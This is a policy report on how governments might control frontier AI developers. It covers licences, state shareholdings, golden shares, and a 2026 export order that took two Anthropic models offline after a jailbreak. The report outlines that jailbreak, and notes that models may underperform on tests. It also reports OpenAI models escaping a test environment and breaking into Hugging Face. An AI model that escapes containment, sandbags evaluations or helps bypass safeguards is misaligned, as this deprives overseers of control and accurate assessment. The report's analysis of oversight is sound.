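Carr's defence is that broadcasters use public airwaves and owe the public something in return. That is true, but Congress also forbade the FCC to censor programmes. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously, in a case about New York's insurance regulator, that officials can't threaten companies with regulatory action to punish someone else's speech. Such rulings help only if a company is willing to sue. Paramount and Verizon got their deals approved, so they had no refusal to challenge in court.

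The broader the licensing test, the more easily officials can demand changes that have little to do with the licensed activity. An NRC official who wanted a utility to change its hiring policy would have to explain what the policy had to do with radiation, whereas the FCC only has to say that it is considering the public interest. An AI licence that depended on the public interest would give officials the same opportunity, and it might also raise free-speech problems.

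### When a power on paper works

A shutdown power is most useful when an order takes effect before the court case and the regulator can defend it under the statute. The Biblis order took effect before the court case, but the regulator could not defend it under the statute, so the reactor stopped and the state faced a claim for damages. A legislature could make officials less nervous by ruling out compensation for short safety stops ordered in good faith, while still compensating companies that it closes for policy reasons. It should also pay the regulator's staff well enough to keep people who can write orders that courts will uphold.

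Politics is harder to fix, particularly in the United States, where Congress can no longer count on protecting officials from dismissal to keep a licensing agency independent. A new AI regulator there would probably answer to the president from the start. If the president supported a strict regulator, this would make it stronger, since nobody in the government could easily obstruct its orders. But a president friendly with a developer could stop it from issuing an order at all.

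Congress could still write some limits into the licence itself, like the 72-hour limit on repairing a reactor's diesel generator, and require the agency to publish its reasons for any exception. A president can dismiss a commissioner quickly, but removing a limit from every licence normally takes a public procedure, and opponents can challenge the result in court.

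## What shares and board seats give a government that a licence does not

Shareholders and directors can take part in decisions that a regulator may hear about only later, such as what a company will build next and who will run it. Since 2025 the US government has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the free-market think tank American Action Forum. The terms vary so much that the government has less power over Intel, where it agreed to take nearly a tenth of the shares, than over US Steel, where it holds a single share.

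### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, to the US Commerce Department. In return, the government would pay Intel $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. Intel (2025) announced that the stake would be passive, with no board seat and no "governance or information rights".

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out how the government must vote its shares. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It can vote freely only on matters that would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Someone who bought the same number of shares on the stock market would have more power, because they could vote freely on everything. If officials thought Intel was running its factories dangerously, they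 couldn't use the government's votes to replace the directors.

The agreement does protect one government policy, keeping Intel in the business of making chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At the share price in early November 2026, about $55, it would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth roughly $13 billion. Intel could still sell the business, but the government's large discount would come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

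The government didn't receive all the shares at once. Intel issued about 275 million when the deal closed and set aside the rest, to be released as it received payments for a secure chipmaking programme. It released about 24 million more in the nine months to 26 September 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. Intel has also diluted the government's stake by selling 242 million new shares to other investors, according to Boardroom Alpha. Since late August 2026 the government has been free to sell its shares through public offerings.

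Officials influenced Intel before the government owned any of it. On 7 August 2025 President Trump called for the company's chief executive to resign, while his administration was withholding Intel's grants. Eleven days later a Commerce Department lawyer proposed exchanging the grants for shares. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* quotes Intel's notes, which record the lawyer warning the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He added that he couldn't predict what would happen if Intel refused. The board approved the deal within days.

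An Intel shareholder is suing the directors for giving in to the government. Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the grant money available immediately. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that a judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Whatever the court decides, the government's leverage came from its control over the grants, and it could have used that leverage without becoming a shareholder.

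OpenAI's reported offer to the government was also mainly about money. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. According to Rai's *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake as Trump weighs public share*, OpenAI wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, through a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion (Eastern Eye, *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*). The offer appears to have remained a proposal in December 2026.

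Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5% shareholder can only vote, propose resolutions and ask other investors for support. Special founders' shares can weaken its position further. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. The US government used an order rather than a shareholder vote when it wanted Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models in June 2026.

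### The veto at US Steel

The government's golden share in US Steel is more useful than its Intel shares because it carries vetoes. The Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, and Trump's approval depended on the golden share. Under US Steel's charter, the company needs the written consent of the president or his nominee to:

- cut or delay the investment that Nippon Steel promised;
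- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States;
- buy a competing American business;
- close or idle certain plants before agreed dates.

The government can also appoint one director. The charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The share pays no dividend, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has called it perpetual.

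In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan.

An explosion at US Steel's Clairton coke plant had killed two workers a month earlier, but none of the golden share's listed vetoes covers how the company maintains its coke ovens. Federal safety agencies investigated the explosion under powers they have over any company.

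A golden share in an AI developer could carry different vetoes, such as requiring the government's consent before the company starts a very large training run, releases a model or moves model weights abroad. These would resemble hold points in a nuclear licence, but the share wouldn't provide inspectors to check whether the company had gone ahead without consent. It also wouldn't let the government stop an activity already under way unless its terms included that power.

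### Whom a director works for

Under Delaware law, a director chosen by a government has the same duties to the company and its shareholders as the other directors. Most large American companies, including the main AI developers, are incorporated in Delaware. Courts there don't recognise any special duty to the class of shareholders who elected a director, as Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) note. A government with a board seat therefore can't count on its director to follow its instructions.

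In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to broaden directors' duties. He argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider what was best for the economy as a whole. The court dismissed the case and held that directors must serve the interests of their own company.

Suppose an AI developer finds that a model it is training could help people make a biological weapon. Ministers want the company to pause for six months, but its closest competitor is still training a similar model. The government's director can't vote for the pause just because a minister asked for it. The director can argue that an attack would destroy the company's reputation and expose it to huge legal claims, because these are risks to the company. That argument is much weaker if most of the harm would fall on other people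 and nobody could trace it to the model.

This limit matters less when the board agrees with the government. Courts rarely overturn a business decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so a board that chose to pause training would probably be safe from shareholder lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a wider public purpose. Delaware lets shareholders with at least 2% of the stock sue to enforce this balance, so a government with 5% could do so. But judges defer heavily to directors in these cases too, and a lawsuit would be a slow way to stop a training run.

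A licence avoids the conflict by changing what the company may legally do. Directors may not break the law for profit, so if a licence condition requires the pause, every director has a duty to comply, whether or not the government has a seat on the board.

### Sanders's proposal for half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the government shareholder votes and the legal freedom to use them. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, leaving the government with half. It would have to do this for each class of shares, so a founder could not keep control through shares with extra votes.

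A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put as many representatives on each board as those votes allowed. The bill would override Delaware's rule on directors' duties. It would let the representatives promote five goals, including public safety, even against the company's financial interests, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. It could usually elect its own directors too, because some shareholders don't vote, though united opposition could produce a tie. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, emphasises this blocking power. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the public should have "the ability to stand up and say no".

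The commission might still struggle to stop a dangerous race between companies. The bill forbids it to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour. If it made OpenAI and Anthropic pause the same kind of training at the same time, other shareholders in either company could argue that it had broken this rule. If it made only one of them pause, the other could get ahead. American Action Forum worries instead that representatives with identical goals would end up coordinating the companies anyway, and asks how anyone would enforce the ban. A licensing authority avoids this problem because it can apply the same condition to every developer.

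The commission's independence also looks doubtful. Under the bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of protection for the Federal Trade Commission 11 days after Sanders introduced his bill, and it would probably also reject it for a body that controlled half the votes at every major AI company. The president could then influence the boards of all these companies by dismissing a few commissioners.

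The commission would face a competing pressure to protect the fund's income. The bill allows yearly spending worth 5% of the fund's value, which Sanders expects to pay each American about $1,000 at first. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. Voters counting on the money might object if a commissioner delayed a profitable model.

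The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later action. Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### When the state already owns the reactors

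Several governments own nuclear operators that a separate authority regulates. These cases are the best available evidence on whether ownership makes a licence unnecessary.

The French state owned about 85% of the electricity company EDF in 2016. Tests that year suggested some of EDF's reactors had steam generators made from steel with too much carbon, which can make the metal more likely to crack. In October the French nuclear safety authority ordered EDF to test five reactors within three months, which required shutting them down. Winter was approaching, when France uses the most electricity, and the state had promised to put €3 billion into EDF, so as an owner it stood to lose from the order.

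The following September the authority ordered EDF to stop all four reactors at Tricastin, in southern France. An earthquake could have breached the embankment of a canal next to the plant and caused a flood. EDF had found and reported this weakness, but disagreed that the reactors needed to stop while it strengthened the embankment. The reactors stayed off until December. The order came from the regulator, although the state had enough votes to choose most of EDF's shareholder-elected directors.

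The Japanese state took control of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. A public fund invested ¥1 trillion and received just over half the votes. TEPCO needed to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to help pay for the disaster. In 2020 an employee there used a colleague's identity card to get into the control room, and the company also left broken intruder detectors without adequate replacements. In April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so it couldn't load a reactor and restart it.

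The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced in August 2022 that he wanted two of the plant's reactors running again from the following summer. But the NRA kept the ban in place until December 2023 because of the security failures, which the government's majority ownership had not prevented.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) belongs to the US government, and the president appoints its directors with the Senate's approval. TVA still needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its seven reactors. In 2011 the NRC gave TVA's Browns Ferry plant a red finding, the most serious grade, over a failed valve in an emergency cooling system. State ownership also does not seem to stop a company from misleading its regulator. In 2020 the NRC proposed fines of about $900,000 over how TVA had started up a reactor at Watts Bar in 2015, partly because TVA had given it inaccurate information.

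TVA also shows how politics can disrupt control through ownership. In spring 2025 Trump dismissed enough directors to leave the board without the quorum it needed for major decisions, and it remained short of directors for most of the year. The NRC's inspections of TVA's reactors didn't depend on the board having a quorum.

In these cases, governments that could choose a company's directors still relied on a regulator to stop reactors or keep them shut down. The cases don't show what those governments would have done without a regulator. The French state may have left safety to the regulator because it knew the regulator would deal with it. The record also probably understates what owners do, because an owner can tell its company to fix something without announcing it, whereas regulators usually publish their orders.

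None of the three countries has had a similar state-owned operator without a regulator. The closest example is Windscale in northern England, where a reactor that the state's atomic energy body ran without an outside licensor caught fire in 1957. Parliament introduced nuclear site licences two years later. But Windscale was an early reactor making plutonium for bombs, and its operators were under great pressure to produce it quickly. One accident under those conditions can't show how a modern state-owned company would behave without a licence.

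### The instruments side by side

The table compares what each instrument normally provides by itself. A contract or statute can add to any of them.

| | Minority stake or one board seat | Majority stake | Golden share | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state can order | Nothing; it can vote and argue | Nothing directly; it can replace directors who refuse | Nothing; it can block listed decisions | Whatever the statute and conditions allow, including a stop |
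| Speed | Until the next board or shareholder meeting | Days to months, depending on the company's rules | Immediate, once the company proposes a listed decision | Hours or days, if the order takes effect before a hearing |
| Access to information | Published accounts; a director also sees board papers | Board papers and anything its directors can obtain | What it needs to judge a listed decision | Inspections, safety records and compulsory reports |
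| Reach across rival firms | Only firms it has invested in | Only firms it controls, with competition law limiting coordination | Only firms that have issued one | Every firm that carries on the licensed activity |
| After a sale | Ends when the state sells its shares | Ends when the state sells control | Usually survives when other owners sell | The new owner must meet the conditions or get its own licence |
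| Conflict of interest | The state gains when profits rise | Strongest, since the state may also have to cover losses | Small, if the share pays nothing | No stake in profits, though officials may still favour the industry |
| Cost to the state | The price of the shares | Usually very high | Little or nothing | Staff and inspections, often covered by fees |

The conflict of interest could also affect companies the government doesn't own. According to Intel's notes, the Commerce Department lawyer told the company to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. If a government owned part of one AI developer and licensed its competitors, those competitors would have good reason to doubt that it was treating them equally.

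### What an owner can do that a licensor can't

A board seat gives a government earlier information than most licences do. Directors may discuss a new data centre or a change in research strategy long before the company applies for any permission. Officials could use that time to prepare, for example by hiring specialists who understand the new technology. Company law restricts what a director can pass on, so the government would need an agreement allowing its director to share confidential papers. The US government took shares in Intel without a board seat or rights to information.

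Directors also decide how to spend the company's money and whom to appoint. Britain's nuclear regulator can stop a licensee from cutting staff if that would make a site less safe, but it can't choose the chief executive or tell the company to spend a tenth of its research budget on safety. A government that controlled the board of an AI developer could do both. Choosing the chief executive could matter more than any single order, because one who takes safety seriously will make many decisions that no regulator ever sees.

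Shares can also make money, whereas licence fees normally only cover a regulator's costs. The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their highest closing price in June 2026, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026), but had fallen to about $24 billion by early November. Both figures include shares that Intel had set aside and might never hand over in full. Even $24 billion is well above the $8.9 billion that the government agreed to pay. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich while other people lose their jobs, a public share of the profits could be worth having even if it did nothing for safety.

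Ownership is most useful for safety when no rule covers the danger. Hesse's ministry lost in court over the Biblis reactor because it hadn't shown that the statute's conditions for a shutdown applied. If the state had controlled the reactor's owner, it could have asked the directors to shut the reactor down as a precaution, without meeting those conditions. AI developers may well discover dangers that no legislature has thought of, and a controlling owner could press the company to act while lawmakers were still writing the rules. Such an owner could also influence the company's work abroad, where a national regulator's inspectors usually have no powers.

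A government can sometimes take a stake in a company faster than it can pass a licensing law. Intel signed its agreement four days after the Commerce Department's first offer. This speed advantage may be smaller for AI developers, because government stakes in them would probably need approval from Congress, as Eastern Eye notes.

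## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the United States had no licensing law for frontier AI, but the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it now needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two most capable models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off within hours. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

### How the models went off and came back

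On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August for developers to let the government test their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The White House shortened the window from 90 days in an earlier draft after the industry objected, according to the R Street Institute. The order also expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences, preclearance or permits for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes.

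Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive alerted US officials, and that the Treasury Secretary and the White House cyber director then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to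 get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

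On 26 June Lutnick approved a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again from 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet its few users.

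### Two accounts of the danger

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Politico reported that officials told Amodei the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

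Anthropic thought the government was overreacting. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact the first statement hadn't mentioned. But it said every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including several older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

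Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence, although the company ran them itself and wanted its product back online. The government hasn't published its own evaluation. If Anthropic is right, removing Fable did little to hinder hackers, who could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The government could reply that Fable has Mythos 5's abilities behind a filter, so a small gap in that filter is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's filter. Anthropic says that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of those abilities, but concedes that someone probably will.

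*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, as terms of release, to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific and includes earlier access for government testers to its models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

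These promises resemble licence conditions, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have a legal duty to keep them, and they are enforced mainly by the possibility of another letter.

### How export law became a licence for AI

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It normally publishes rules listing what needs a licence, but it can also use an is-informed letter to tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

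Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials review applications "with a presumption of denial" under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, so the letter was closer to a ban than an invitation to apply. Although the provision concerns certain countries, the letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these grounds for a worldwide licence requirement "without precedent".

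The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This seems to describe Lutnick's letter exactly. However, the provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a process involving several departments and a public comment period.

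On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no review by other departments and that the department's letter hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is reasonable under section 744.22, which doesn't mention such a review, but weak under section 4817.

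The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. The rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, so the order's legality depended partly on whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives its technology.

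### Does using a model release its technology?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include some of the people best able to fix a jailbreak.

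Some outputs might count as technology too, because the regulations define it to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That could cover instructions for building a hacking tool. But that definition wouldn't easily justify stopping a French student from asking Fable for help with an essay. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their outputs would help someone make.

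That leaves access, where BIS's earlier advisory opinions weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, so its members evidently thought existing law didn't cover it.

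The department's most promising argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The reply in the Harvard Law Review essay is a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The text of the rules therefore seems to favour the order's critics, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

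Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers. No judge ruled on the question, so the department could still send a similar letter and defend it with the same arguments.

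### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. It had already shown officials what the models could do, and it told them who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

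OpenAI complied with the request before agencies had finished the framework that Trump's order called for. There is no public sign that it received an is-informed letter, but it had just seen an order take two of Anthropic's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's pathway. A framework is hardly voluntary if refusing to take part may get a company's product banned abroad. The government got what it wanted through the threat, as it had with EchoStar's spectrum.

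### The order compared with an operating licence

The order shows that a government can quickly stop a commercial AI service without a shareholder vote or a seat on the developer's board. The FCC took 18 months to expel China Telecom, while Lutnick's letter ended users' access to Anthropic's Fable three days after the launch.

Some of this speed was accidental. Export law let Lutnick restrict only foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept Fable running for Americans without fixing the jailbreak. The shutdown was also fast because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to obey an order whose legality was in doubt.

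In other respects the order was a poor substitute for a licence. A nuclear operator knows in advance that it will have 72 hours to repair a failed diesel generator. Anthropic had no published standard to meet for how well Fable resisted jailbreaks, and no published test that would let it restore the model. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If so, a rule banning any model that can be jailbroken would ban every model.

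The government did have something like inspectors. American and British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Kessler told Congress that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original ones justified an emergency order. The department may have had other evidence, but it hasn't published any.

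The government had few options between a request and a ban. A narrower order, like those Britain's nuclear regulator can give for a single process, could have given Anthropic a few days to block the kind of request described in Amazon's report while Fable stayed available for other work. Anthropic made roughly this change, but only after Fable had been offline for more than two weeks.

The letter also gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Officials had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but they could have given Anthropic the details in confidence. Export law protects companies much less than the NRC's rules on shutdown orders, which require the agency to state its grounds and offer a hearing. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a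 company has to make the harder argument that officials exceeded their powers.

The department also singled out one company. It took no action against GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said that model could do the same things. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove the order was retaliation, and Kessler told Congress it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". But without published criteria, the government can't easily show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

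Anthropic's statement on 12 June supported the government having the ability to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had similarly called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

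Such a process could be fast enough for a cyber emergency, since the NRC's rules allow its orders to take effect before the hearing. Congress would have to write equivalent rules for AI, as several current bills attempt to do.

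## What a frontier AI licence would contain, and what the current bills offer

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires AI developers to get permission before they train or release their most powerful models. The main bills in Congress include some parts of a licence, such as incident reports and emergency shutdown orders, but most would not require developers to get permission first.

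### How the idea developed

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. As a condition of the licence, companies would have to test the models before release, manage the risks and report incidents.

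Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments would need safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. They discussed licensing as one way to secure compliance. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that developers need approval before starting large-scale training and again before deploying the model. Salvador based this on US approval of medicines and aircraft, but acknowledged that nobody had settled what evidence should be enough for the second approval.

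Altman, the industry's most famous supporter of licensing, had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### What the licence would attach to

The campaign group ControlAI proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train (an operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers). A data centre or cloud company would need a compute licence if its computers could do more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence.

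A training licence lets the regulator act before the model exists. The threshold, a number of training operations, is also fairly easy to apply because developers budget for those operations in advance. But this number does not measure what the model can do, which also depends on improvements made after the main training run and on how long the model computes when answering.

A large data centre is easier to find than a training run, but ControlAI's threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would also cover many small data centres. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach it. Running at full speed, they would need 100 million seconds, or just over three years, to do the 10²⁵ operations that trigger a training licence. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting a run between many sites, but it would also require licences for universities and ordinary businesses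 that will never train a frontier model.

A licence for releasing a model would resemble the approval of a medicine, and it would come too late for dangers that arise inside the company before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the models was still in internal testing, according to Anadolu Agency.

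Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to companies, not to individual models. Much of the risk depends on how a company protects its model weights, tests its systems and uses them internally, and none of these is a feature of one model. They suggested using a company's spending on AI research as the trigger, which would exempt small developers even if they trained an unusually large model. They weren't specifically arguing for licences, but their reasoning suits licensing, since a regulator granting a licence has to judge whether the applicant is competent.

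Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that the company should hold the licence, but a company-wide licence alone would give the regulator no natural point at which to intervene. Hold points would solve this. As in British nuclear licensing, the licence could name the developer and its data centres, and require the regulator's consent before each large training run and each release.

### A licence for one site

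Suppose a developer trains and runs its models in a single data centre with 100,000 AI chips. It plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site does 4 × 10¹⁹, so the run will take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. With invented deadlines, the licence might work like this:

1. **Application.** The company shows that it controls the site, can protect the weights and has competent staff. It names the people who can stop the computers at any hour.
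2. **Hold point before training.** The company submits a safety case, which gives the size of the run, the dangerous abilities the model might acquire and the test results that would make the company pause. Training can't start until the regulator consents.
3. **Limits during training.** Every ten days the company tests a saved copy of the model. If a result passes an agreed limit, the company has 72 hours to show that its safeguards can handle the new ability. Otherwise it must pause the run without waiting for an order.
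4. **Resident evaluators.** Two of the regulator's employees work alongside the developer's staff. They read logs and test results and run their own tests, but they can't take away a copy of the weights.
5. **Hold points before use.** The company needs consent before its own staff use the model for real work, and again before customers can use it.
6. **Change control.** The company can fix minor faults on its own. It needs consent to remove a safeguard, retrain the model substantially, let it control other computer systems or publish its weights.
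7. **Incident reports.** The company reports stolen weights or a loss of control within 24 hours, and less urgent incidents within 72.
8. **Graduated stop.** The regulator can order the company to block one kind of request, cut off some users, stop all inference or halt training. The company preserves the weights and records, and rehearses each step every three months.

Nuclear and telecommunications regulators have used versions of all eight conditions. The difficulty is measuring compliance, because a regulator today could check some of the conditions reliably but could hardly check others at all.

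| Part of the licence | What a regulator can measure | What has no tested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Operations, checked against the number of chips and how long they ran | How dangerous a run of that size is |
| Protection of weights | Access logs and staged break-ins | Whether the defences would stop a determined foreign intelligence service |
| Dangerous abilities | Scores on tests of skills such as hacking | That an ability is absent, since a model may do worse in a test than it could |
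| Safeguards | How long skilled testers take to get round them | How long is long enough |
| Control of the model | Misbehaviour that appears in logs and tests | How the model will behave in situations nobody has tested |
| Incident reports | The time between discovery and report | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Graduated stop | How long a rehearsal takes | Whether someone is running a copy elsewhere |

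The hold points before training and use would depend mainly on the weak measures. A regulator could confidently refuse consent to a company that had skipped its tests or couldn't protect its weights, but it could be much less confident that a model was safe because it had passed its tests. The 72-hour limit in step 3 has a similar weakness. An AI regulator wouldn't have the kind of operating records a nuclear regulator has, so it would have to start with a guess and revise it.

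### The FRONTIER Act

The bill with the most of these parts is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction to June, but that was when the two released a much longer discussion draft.

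The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the size of the company:

- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the department.
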